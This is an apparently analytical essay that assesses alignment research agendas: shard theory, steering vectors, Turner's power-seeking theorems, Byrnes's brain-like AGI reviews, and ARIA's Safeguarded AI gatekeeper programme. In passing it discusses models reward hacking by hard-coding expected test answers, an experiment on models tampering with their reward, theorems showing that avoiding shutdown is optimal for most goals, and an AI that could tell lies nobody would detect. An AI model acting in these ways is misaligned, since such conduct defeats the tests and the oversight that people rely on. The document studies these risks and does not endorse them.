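Turner later wrote that he had expected the mouse to go to the corner and search there, and sometimes to pursue the cheese directly. This forecast was right, but vague enough that researchers who had never heard of shard theory could have made the same guess, and several readers did. His forecast about visual closeness was more distinctive, but readers learned of it only when they learned the result.

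He published probabilities for a different set of claims. After seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he conjectured that researchers could change important properties of many models by adding and subtracting activations. He recorded his probabilities early in the project and revised them twice before publication.

| Claim about editing by adding and subtracting activations | Early in the project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
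|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games. | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from earlier research. | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The changes in Turner's probabilities show how little evidence he had. The probabilities fell after a few other vectors failed on the mouse, then rose five days later, mostly because of results he had not yet published. Turner and his colleagues later steered the language model GPT-2-XL with a vector made from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and dozens of papers followed. In 2024 he called the conjecture his "most successful prediction ever".

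The claim is fair for language models if "values" includes things like sentiment and toxicity, which the early experiments changed. The evidence he cited in 2024 did not concern Atari agents. He has also reported that his own attempt at Google DeepMind to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with steering vectors failed.

### Turner's verdict on the theory

By the end of 2022 Turner had mostly stopped writing about shard theory. He later explained in a LessWrong discussion that he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the basics. Some readers had told him that everybody already knew the ideas, or that they had come up with them themselves, but he felt that these readers had not understood them. He also came to believe that arguing online achieved little, and that people would take his ideas more seriously if he used them to do something nobody else could.

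One LessWrong reviewer judged that most of shard theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original, because neuroscientists and predictive processing researchers had already made them. Another reader described a similar theory of the lamprey's brain, in which different regions propose behaviours and the strongest bid wins, and thought the overlap made shard theory more likely to be right. A third complained that Turner and Pope were so eager to refute the picture of a rational agent maximizing one goal that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had written about this once in some detail, and that his own view was very much about how intelligence develops from smaller parts.

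In October 2024, Alex Turner judged the theory "broadly correct". He said he and Pope never got far into its interesting parts because they underestimated how much work it would take to explain the first intuitions. He wished he had stated his claims as separate propositions, which are easier to criticize and help the author notice mistakes. He also wished he had called it the "shard frame". This is a considerable concession, because a frame is a way of looking at agents and, unlike a theory, need not make predictions that could fail. He still thought a formal shard theory was possible and hoped to supervise work on it.

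He also conceded that the theory suits chatbots less well than agents like the mouse, because it is less obvious what a chatbot's shards would be. This matters more than he suggests, since language models are now the systems most alignment researchers worry about. He still finds the theory useful for thinking about language models, but has not said what observation would change his mind.

### Is reward the target after all?

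Turner has re-examined his claim about reward more thoroughly than the rest of the theory. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong user's post, recounts the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Critics cited AlphaZero, which uses a search to plan ahead. The formula for updating a network describes only methods without such planning. In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay saying that it concerned these methods, including PPO, which Langosco's team had used for the mouse. The note makes the claim more accurate, but the claim covers far fewer agents than the essay's title suggests.

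A second challenge came from language models that cheat on their tasks, for example by writing out the answers that the tests expect instead of the function they were asked to write. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and by 2025 it was common enough that people asked Turner whether it had refuted his essay. He replied that it had not, because a model that cheats has found an unintended way to pass the tests, whereas his essay was about agents that want the reward signal for its own sake. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead its model Claude to rewrite its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

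The distinction is reasonable, but Turner's own 2022 definition does not draw it clearly. Suppose a faulty test would reject a correct function, and a model that could write that function reliably writes out the expected answers instead. The model is giving up the task to get the reward, which makes it a reward optimizer under a literal reading of the definition. The Anthropic experiment also tests only whether a model interferes with its reward, and Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model does its ordinary work to get reward. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may just be using "reward" to mean doing well.

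He withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had argued that an agent cannot learn to seek reward early in training because it does not yet know what reward is. But a language model has already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and he wrote that he had missed this because he did not understand such models well enough. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may also have read that clever AIs seek reward and come to imitate them.

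Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately trains for one, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show a system that chooses reward over its task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, without instructions or examples telling it to, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The last condition is stricter than the 2022 definition, so even widespread cheating on tests could not refute the new prediction. Even so, outsiders can check this prediction more easily than any of his other claims about reward.

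### The power-seeking theorems

The essay on reward also undermined Turner's own earlier work. As a doctoral student, he had set out to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to gain power and avoid being shut down. He defined the power of a situation s as the average value an agent could obtain from it over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

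Here V* is the total reward that the best policy for R would earn, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a dead end or right to a room with three exits, and it stays forever wherever it ends up. The reward for each of the four final places is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of the left branch is 1/2, the average of one number, and the power of the right branch is 3/4, the average of the largest of three. The best of the four places is on the right three times out of four, so the right branch is optimal for most reward functions. If the dead end stands for being switched off, staying on is optimal for most reward functions. Turner proved much more general versions of this, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021.

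The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function. If training does not make agents pursue their reward, the theorems have little bearing on the agents it produces. Turner acknowledged this in October 2024, writing that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal without saying so. He was proud of the mathematics, and counted 281 theorems in his thesis, but he sometimes fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop "(potentially) misleading people" about what reinforcement learning is likely to produce.

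He judged this paper more harshly than shard theory, and his criticism was more specific because he named the faulty assumption. Readers can check that the theorems depend on it. The proofs are still correct, so the paper is an unusually clear case of a theorist doing sound mathematics and later deciding that it answered the wrong question.

On the same occasion he graded his first research topic, how to penalize an AI for having a large impact on its surroundings. His method discouraged an agent from changing its ability to achieve a range of randomly chosen goals, and it worked in simulated environments. He wrote that it had not yet mattered for AGI. He had worried about robots that break vases while cleaning, but now doubted that a robot built on a language model would take a request to clean so literally.

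### Claims that remain ungraded

Turner wanted shard theory stated as separate propositions. Lawrence Chan, one of the reviewers of Wentworth's agenda, had partly done this in 2022 by summarising the theory in nine theses. In his October 2024 verdict, Turner didn't assess the theses individually. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later LessWrong discussion, reopened several of them on the grounds that models which reason in words let researchers see more of how they decide.

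| Claim | Turner's later position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards. | Kept, as a "frame" | The mouse's choices depend on context. Turner finds chatbots harder to describe this way. |
| Reward is a poor description of what an agent pursues. | Kept, but narrowed to certain training methods | Models often cheat on tests but rarely tamper with rewards. |
| Shards that can plan will seize power from the others. | No separate grade | The mouse study did not test this. |
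| Values depend heavily on the course of training and little on the network's design. | No separate grade | The mouse study examined only one network. |
| Developers can reliably shape an agent's values by changing when it is rewarded. | No separate grade | Rewards for cheese also produced a pull towards the corner. |
| "Goal misgeneralization", in which an agent learns an unintended goal, is not a problem for alignment. | Milder version kept: a mixture of goals is acceptable if the good ones are strong | The mouse is itself a standard example of the problem. |
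| The theory describes how human values form. | Covered only by "broadly correct" | No experiment on people |

One respondent in the chain-of-thought discussion thought shard theory described people and current language models fairly well, but called it "dangerously incomplete" and its conclusions about alignment largely wrong. The evidence roughly fits this assessment. The mouse results support the theory's descriptions of how agents behave, but the claims that would reassure a developer are mostly untested.

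*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examined planning more closely than the mouse study did. It analysed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels store the direction in which each box should move. The network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a plan hits an obstacle, it erases the last few steps and tries another route. Training can therefore produce a real planner even in a specialised network. Shard theory allows for planning, since in Chan's summary the shards bid for plans, but Turner's team had not worked out how the mouse's goals combine into a decision.

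The claim about network design would be fairly easy to test. One reader asked whether the mouse results would hold for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and trains on what the model predicts. The reader offered even odds that a version trained on the same mazes would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time, wherever the cheese was. If it did, the agent's design would matter much more than the thesis implies.

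## Byrnes's yearly reviews of brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes studies how the brain comes to find things like a friend's smile rewarding, which shard theory takes as given. He thinks AI developers may one day need to write something like that mechanism in code. Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a research fellow at the Astera Institute, which has funded his work since August 2022. He has published reviews of his research for 2022, 2024 and 2025. In them he is frank about how his understanding changed, but he names almost no result whose absence would count as a failure.

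### Why he studies compassion

Byrnes sets out his threat model in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He believes it is more powerful than the algorithms behind language models and that nobody understands it yet. He expects someone to eventually work it out or reinvent it, and AGI and then superintelligence to follow.

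Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn by reinforcement. It would build a model of the world, use the model to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, and learn which outcomes are good from a reward function that its programmers have to write. At first the programmers could try an obvious reward function, watch the AI cheat, switch it off and try another. Byrnes thinks this trial and error will fail catastrophically once the AI is capable enough. He hopes developers who notice the danger in time will search the literature for a better reward function, and he wants them to find one there.

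Byrnes uses humans as his working example. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts life almost blank, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely fixed by genes. The steering subsystem supplies rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, and penalties, such as pain. Some of its circuits also give rise to compassion, spite and a sense of fairness. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk magazine, calls this picture a "remarkable synthesis" and agrees that alignment researchers can learn from how the steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain.

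Byrnes gave two reasons in 2022 for studying the social circuits. The modest one is that researchers will want to predict what goals an AI will develop from its reward function and training environment, and humans are real examples they can use to test such predictions. The bolder one is that developers could borrow from human instincts directly, though he wants them to leave out some traits, such as bloodlust and teenage angst. An AI with human drives but no human childhood might also develop quite different goals from a person's.

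The main difficulty is that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity will stand for which person. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you react very differently than if he had named Fang, although the two sentences sound nearly identical. The hypothalamus has no built-in concept of Xiu or Fang, yet something in the brain has to connect the right thought to the right feeling. Byrnes wants an explanation that is written almost like a computer program, fits everyday behaviour and evolution, and describes steps that neurons could carry out.

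### Three reviews in four years

| Year reviewed | Earlier plan | What he did | What he concluded | What he planned next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None cited | Until May he wrote a 15-post introduction to brain-like AGI safety. In the second half of the year he spent roughly 45% of his research time on social instincts, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach. | He still did not know how social instincts work, but felt he was making steady progress. | Keep the same split of time, and begin matching theories of social instincts to the neuroscience literature. |
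| 2024 | None for 2024, since he had skipped the previous review | He clarified his ideas about social status, wrote eight posts on how people picture their own minds, and proposed a mechanism for several social instincts. | "It was a banner year!" Many details were still hazy. | Think about the big picture of safe AGI, then probably return to neuroscience. Probably turn some posts into a journal paper in the spring. |
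| 2025 | As in the row above | He worked mostly on the alignment problem itself, with some neuroscience, economics and outreach. | Both of his ideas for a solution have severe problems, though he understands them better. | Solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI or prove that it has no solution, or make progress towards either. |

Byrnes skipped a year of reviews, so he left no public plan for 2024. Readers can judge that year's work only against what he wrote in December 2022, that he did not know how social instincts work, and by that standard he did well.

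As of mid-September 2026, Byrnes's list of LessWrong posts included no 2026 review. He published the 2022 and 2025 reviews in December, so a 2026 review was not yet late.

### The banner year

For years Byrnes had suspected that social instincts depend on what he calls transient empathetic simulations, brief moments in which one person's brain imitates what another person is feeling. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he writes that he had lacked an example of a particular instinct that worked this way and had been confused about how the brain would carry it out.

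The example came in late 2023, when he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He found that he didn't understand social status well enough to use the idea, so he spent early 2024 studying it and replaced a flawed post of his own. He spent most of the remaining year looking for a mechanism, with many failed attempts. The mechanism he settled on surprised him because it produces compassion and spite as well as the wish to be liked. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, posted in July 2026, he described four kinds of reward that it produces.

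| The other person is | Reward from their feelings in general | Reward when they are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| A friend or someone you admire | Sympathy: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad. | Approval: it feels good when they think well of you. |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good. | Provocation: you want to pick a fight. |

If you cook for a friend, sympathy makes you glad that she enjoys the food, and approval makes you glad that she is pleased with you. Byrnes thinks approval has this effect even when you only imagine the friend, and that it grows into pride and a wish to follow social norms.

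In 2024 he went from having no specific hypothesis to having one, which may or may not be correct. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, and nobody has measured what most of them do, so he may be unable to settle some questions from existing research. A year later he reported an "important correction" to the post on liking and admiring that he had rewritten in early 2024.

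### Why 2025 felt like mud

Byrnes wrote that his 2024 research had felt like zipping down a street, and that turning to alignment in 2025 felt like wading through waist-deep mud. A footnote to the 2025 review gives three reasons. Neuroscientists have run many relevant experiments, whereas nobody can experiment on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist. The question of how social instincts work certainly has an answer, but the alignment problem may not. He also thinks he understands most of the neuroscience, with only small gaps, and can't yet say the same of alignment.

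These differences make 2024, Byrnes's best year, a poor guide to how quickly the agenda will reach its goal, because his progress that year was on the part of the problem that evolution has already solved.

Byrnes has had two rough ideas for a solution since at least 2022. In the first, developers give the AI particular desires, such as to follow the law or to invent a better solar cell. In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he dates his post on this plan to March 2023. His main objection is that a brain-like AI never stops learning. It will form new concepts and discover options that its developers never considered, and the desires they gave it may not carry over to these. He is also uneasy that no creature has ever had a motivation system like this, so nobody has experience of how it goes wrong.

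The second plan is to build something like human social instincts into the reward function. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, which suggests the plan could work in principle. Byrnes's biggest worry is that the instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power. These conditions would have to last as long as the AI runs, and he doubts developers can provide them.

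He called both plans a "hacky mess". During 2025 he realised that they are two points on a spectrum, but this did not help because he disliked the whole spectrum. He wrote that the problems might not be solvable and that he had no better ideas.

### What he did with the 2026 plan

Byrnes ended the 2025 review with two next steps: to work out what happens if developers give an AGI something like human social instincts, and to keep studying whether an AI's desires survive as it learns. His July 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which took about four months of work, addresses both.

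Byrnes argues that sympathy alone would produce a ruthless AI that maximises pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval would have to restrain the AI by making it proud of being honest and helpful. But pride might work only while there is some chance of getting caught. Byrnes tests this on himself in an imagined dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist notes that Byrnes pictures being found out when he is tempted to lie, whereas a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught even by people who would hardly mind the lie, and that he readily annoys people when he is sure he is right. The optimist takes this as evidence that what Byrnes cares about is being an honest person.

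He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a certain way. One person's introspection is weak evidence for this, especially since he has never held that kind of power.

Byrnes's favourite design is now a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would hate being confused, take pride in sharing what it works out, and advise people on how to protect the world from other AIs. He admits that this resembles his own temperament, but writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Among other problems, the AI might give correct advice that nobody believes.

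Byrnes found a dilemma in the question about learning. If developers keep correcting the AI with a signal that marks its behaviour as honest or dishonest, the signal will eventually be wrong in some situations, and the AI will learn the wrong thing. If they stop correcting it, its concepts will keep changing until its earlier lessons no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes had kept rejecting each option in turn. He now leans towards continued correction, mainly because human society already works that way. He also withdrew his 2025 intuition that pausing some corrections would help make an AI less ruthless.

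Next, Byrnes wants to study why people's personalities differ. Some people make the world safer and others make it worse, so a developer who copies human drives into an AI has to know which variations in those drives produce which kind of person.

### How the reviews fare on the five checks

Byrnes states his aims in advance and later reports on some of them. In the 2025 review he wrote that his plan had been to apply his knowledge to alignment, "and that's what I did". The 2024 review does include that plan. But he had also expected to return to neuroscience afterwards and to write a paper for a peer-reviewed neuroscience journal that spring. In 2025 he says that his break from neuroscience "drags on". He doesn't mention the journal paper, although he did post a 200-page version of his introductory series on a preprint server. The journal paper was the only item in the three plans with its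 own date, so it was the only one that any reader could have marked as kept or missed.

Byrnes's main aim for 2026 is to make progress towards a solution or towards a proof that there isn't one. Almost any year of serious work would achieve that. He says that a solution would include pseudocode for a reward function and a training environment, so he could easily have set a stricter aim. For example, he could have given readers something definite to look for by promising to publish one candidate reward function by December, along with the situations in which he expects it to fail.

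Byrnes explains his difficulties well. Besides saying why he got bogged down, he reports giving up on an essay about worlds with several competing AGIs, a subject related to a follow-up he had hoped to write since 2022. He had many notes but was still confused, and he had come to expect that a single AI would dominate anyway.

Despite the bad year, Byrnes says his overall plan for 2026 is the same as for 2025. That is reasonable after one year on a hard problem. The two next steps were much narrower, and by July he had worked on both and revised some of his views.

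Reviews like these are good at showing where a researcher's time went and which ideas he dropped. That suits Byrnes, who asks readers each time to tell him if he should be working on something else. The reviews are much worse at showing how far he still has to go. Byrnes reports that his list of things learned since 2024 became long, but he left it out of the review, and even a long list would not show whether ten more such years would be enough. He also gives no probability of success. In a footnote on the odds of catastrophe, he describes the point three-quarters of the way through a film when the hero has lost all his powers and the villain is stronger than ever. Readers can tell from this that he is pessimistic, but they cannot compare it with next year's answer.

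### The bet against language models

All three reviews open with a warning, attributed to the preacher D. L. Moody, that we should fear failure less than succeeding at something that doesn't matter. Byrnes's work could succeed and still not matter if the first dangerous AI turns out to be a language model.

Byrnes answered this worry in almost the same words in 2024 and 2025. His "diplomatic" answer was that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so some researchers should prepare for the brain-like kind, which gets far less attention. His undiplomatic answer was that language models will probably stop improving before they reach what he calls AGI. In both years he conceded that this had not happened yet and added a self-deprecating "But any day now, right?" The forecast has no date, so he can repeat it in each yearly review.

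*My research agenda and work*, another alignment researcher's account of their plans, argues, contrary to Byrnes, that the most important systems to align are language models with continuous learning and better self-direction added, because developers will probably reach AI capable of taking over this way. It acknowledges that Byrnes's kind of AI could reach that capability first if language models have some built-in limitation.

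Byrnes believes they do, and he defended part of the case in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, also from July 2026. He argues that language models owe most of their abilities to imitating human text, and comparatively little to the reinforcement learning that follows. Suppose that random output would solve a task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that imitation raises this to 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Counting one bit for each doubling of the probability, the two stages contribute

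log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits and log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits.

If so, language models should do best where people have left plenty of ideas to copy. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go without any human games to copy.

Readers found weaknesses in this argument. One asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their computing power on reinforcement learning if it contributed so little. In reply, Byrnes reworded a heading to compare how much information each kind of training conveys, instead of how much ability. Another reader pointed out that some bits matter more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up bits but has nothing to do with danger, while a model's goals and ways of reasoning might take up very few bits and matter enormously. Byrnes said he basically agreed. After these concessions, the argument gives his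 bet little support, because ten important bits could make a language model dangerous. He also expects more reinforcement learning to make the models more ruthless.

A third reader asked whether any of this changed his view of the risk from language models. Byrnes answered that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever", and said that he was stating this opinion without defending it. He is confident that language models could not wipe out humanity and go on to colonise the galaxy. He is "less confident" about whether they could wipe out humanity without being able to survive afterwards. He leans towards no, but would like many more people to work on that danger. He also finds it "tricky" to turn the supposed limitation into predictions about what future models will be unable to do, so outsiders have no way to test his claim.

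Byrnes accepts that his July notes are "moot" if his assumptions about brain-like AGI turn out to be false. Some people are trying to build it, including some of his colleagues at Astera. He writes that not all of these colleagues share his view of extinction risk.

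## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Byrnes and the other researchers set their own aims and chose whether to report on them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, published budgets, deadlines and measures of success for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA wanted to show that an AI could control something as important as a power grid with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It cancelled or replaced much of the plan in late 2025 and early 2026, before most of the deadlines arrived.

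### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that ordinary testing can find problems with an AI but gives little confidence that none remain. Testers put a limited set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, but users will ask it other things. He wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition C in an infinite family I of plausible ones:

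for every C in I, P(unsafe outcome | AI system, C) ≤ p.

Safeguarded AI combines three components. A world model describes the relevant part of the world mathematically. A safety specification defines which outcomes count as harm and how likely they may be. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification if the world model is accurate. Dalrymple called the combination a "gatekeeper". Other AIs would help write the model and search for the proof, but nobody would have to trust them, because people would audit the model and a small, thoroughly checked program would check the proof.

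Dalrymple suggested electricity as one application. In an invented example, a town needs 90 megawatts, and a wind farm supplies 70 and a gas plant 20. An AI controller has to choose the settings for the next ten minutes.

1. Engineers and their AI assistants write the world model. It allows the wind farm's output to fall by up to 30 MW in ten minutes and the gas plant's to rise by up to 20.
2. The grid operator and the public agree on a specification. The chance that the controller causes a blackout that would not have happened without it must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.
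3. The controller proposes leaving everything as it is. The verifier rejects this and returns a counterexample: if wind falls to 40 MW and gas rises to 40, the town gets only 80.
4. The controller proposes keeping a 15 MW battery ready as well. The worst case is now 95 MW, so the verifier accepts.
5. If the controller cannot find a provably safe plan in time, a backup controller takes over. The previous check has already established that the backup can keep the lights on, perhaps by burning more gas.

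The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods, so to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the chance of a larger fall in wind in each period must be below about 1 in 500 million. No weather record is long enough to confirm that, so the engineers would have to derive it from theory. Dalrymple planned for people to review every change to a model, and for a monitor to warn when the real system stopped behaving as modelled. He also limited early applications to systems that scientists already understand and can predict reasonably well.

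### Objectives, budgets and dates

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a claim sceptics make. ARIA added budgets and dates in a series of calls for proposals, all titled *Safeguarded AI*, including calls on theory (April 2024), applications (August 2024), sociotechnical work (October 2024), software (February 2025) and machine learning (April and June 2025).

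| Area | Claim to disprove | Budget in the calls | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: theory, software and interfaces | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. | £14.2 million for software and interfaces | May 2026: the machine-learning organisation approves the software requirements. About June 2026: ARIA decides whether each software team continues. September 2026: the theorists deliver a full specification of the languages for models, safety requirements and proofs. August or September 2027: the software is finished. |
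| Tools: social and legal questions | As above | £3.4 million, then £1 million | March 2025: projects begin and last up to 18 months. About late 2026: second call. |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would cost too much to compete. | £1 million, then £18 million | 2026 to the end of 2027: milestones that ARIA would agree with the winning team |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems. | £5.4 million, then about £8 million | July 2026: ARIA chooses two to four applications to develop fully. End of 2027: teams deliver usable products or real pilots. |

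Some of these targets would be easy to check, such as whether a grid operator was running a pilot by the end of 2027. Other measures were much less clear-cut. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by "subjective review". They could do well on both without producing a language that any engineer could use.

ARIA planned a stricter review of the software teams after 12 months. It would assess whether the teams building the central software had worked out what it needed to do, and whether the teams building interfaces had designed and tested a small set of them. A team that failed could lose the rest of its funding. None of the researchers in the earlier sections faced an outside review like this.

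### How the machine-learning award would have worked

ARIA planned to give the £18 million to one British non-profit. Companies and universities could help set it up but could not hold the award, because ARIA doubted they would meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

The organisation's four technical objectives were to help people write formal world models, reason reliably with those models, verify that a plan is safe, and train controllers that perform well within the safety limits. Applicants had to propose their own milestones. According to ARIA, its staff would have refined these with the winning team at the start of the project. The team would have reported on progress and costs every quarter until the end of 2027.

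Applicants also had to provide information on the application form that few researchers give: for each objective, a proposed numerical measure, existing tools' scores on it, and a prediction of how the score would change over two years. The prediction had to allow for general improvements in AI.

Suppose existing tools could prove safety in 20% of a set of test problems, and a team predicted that this would rise to 70% by the end of 2027, or to 50% with general improvements alone. If ordinary commercial models then reached 65% without the team's help, ARIA would know that the team was not responsible for most of the gain, which it could not learn from a researcher's report that the year went well.

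The arrangement still had weaknesses. ARIA and the winning team would have set the milestones together, and both would have wanted the project to look successful. Much of the work would also have been secret, because Dalrymple feared that the methods could help people misuse AI and wanted strict controls on model weights and most of the concrete algorithms. The public, much like MIRI's donors in 2019, might not have seen most of the results, although ARIA's staff would have.

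ARIA first offered £1 million to as many as five small teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In its April call, it warned that it might fund none of them in the second phase. Dalrymple had raised a similar doubt in 2024, when he said he was still trying to figure out whether Britain could attract strong enough teams for this area.

### The pivot

ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple describes the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Shortly before the 1 October application deadline, he mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

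He explained that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. He did not say how good the applicants were, so it is unclear whether ARIA would have funded an outstanding team, or whether his earlier worry about finding one had also come true.

ARIA next changed the applications area, moving it towards cybersecurity in early 2026. It dropped the second phase, which was to have produced working systems for industries such as energy and transport. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives another reason for the change. The original plan was to offer a much safer way of deploying powerful AI than general access through a chat service. That plan assumed developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, which ARIA now considers false. ARIA deserves credit for saying that this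 hypothesis failed, though Dalrymple's first thesis had not listed it as something the programme would test.

At about the same time, Dalrymple became a technical advisor after almost three years as director, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, succeeded him. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, had earlier led HACMS, an American military research programme on software whose security could be proved mathematically. That work was close to the field Safeguarded AI was now entering.

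The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA had moved the £18 million from machine learning to the tools. International agreement on the gatekeeper had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

Accepting the second reason means giving up much of the original strategy. Dalrymple had used a simplified game-theory model to argue that rival AI developers might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. They would do so if the approach could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Ammann did not say whether either condition now looked harder to meet. She also did not give evidence that agreement had become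 less likely, or estimate how likely it had been before.

The tools area grew from controlling physical systems to helping large numbers of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and scientific models with proofs attached. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect power and water systems that now communicate over the internet. Ammann pointed to HACMS as evidence that the approach can work, because its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. But the effort of writing proofs has grown too quickly with system size, and she hopes AI will change this.

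In August 2024, however, ARIA had steered applicants away from verified software. ARIA exists to change people's views of what is possible or valuable, and it thought AI researchers already considered verified software possible and valuable. Ammann answers that AI could make software verification practical on a much larger scale, and that AI's growing skill at hacking has made it urgent. These are good reasons to change course, but ARIA originally set out to show that safety guarantees could work for physical systems such as the grid, and a successful cybersecurity project would not show that.

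### Whether AI progress was faster than expected

Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He cited METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Ammann also linked to a capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

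METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, the length had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, six months would have raised it from 60 minutes to

60 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 109 minutes.

In March 2026, a correction to METR's method lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would put GPT-5's estimate at about 171 minutes, still far above the old trend. By May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer ones.

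Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the same conclusion. The best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Dalrymple published his thesis two months before that change, so anyone extrapolating from the trend at the time would have underestimated later progress. On both measures, Ammann's first reason accurately describes what happened after early 2024.

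It explains less convincingly what changed between June 2025, when ARIA invited applications for the £18 million, and the autumn, when it stopped. Epoch's later figure, for September 2024 to September 2026, is about 14 points a year, so by this measure progress had been fast but fairly steady for some time before the call. ARIA had also told applicants to assume that progress would not slow down. Dalrymple may have needed several more models before he trusted the trend, which would be reasonable. But he had not published a forecast of AI progress, so nobody else can check how far the models exceeded his expectations.

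Neither measure covers the abilities that the cancelled organisation would have developed. METR's tasks are mainly about software, and so is Ammann's main example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists without help. Epoch's researchers estimated that this work would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. An AI system can be very good at programming and still write a poor model of a power grid, because part of the difficulty is knowing which facts about wind, cables and demand to include.

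Dalrymple forecast that general models would soon acquire the necessary abilities, and ARIA could score that forecast cheaply. ARIA has published four objectives and asked applicants to propose a measure for each. It could choose one measure per objective, run the best commercial models on them at the end of 2027, and publish the results. If the models did badly, that would show that cancelling the award had left a gap general models had not filled.

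### What the first-phase teams delivered

ARIA had paid teams to write proposals for the machine-learning award, and those proposals lost their purpose when the award disappeared. In the applications area, ARIA funded nine teams, and Oxford researchers led two of the projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let all the first-phase applications projects run to their planned end and said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress.

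The programme page describes the results of only one of these teams. SAILS, led by the heads of the start-up HASH, studied how AI could make the supply of medicines more reliable. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for a gatekeeper. It is now working with industrial partners on AI products.

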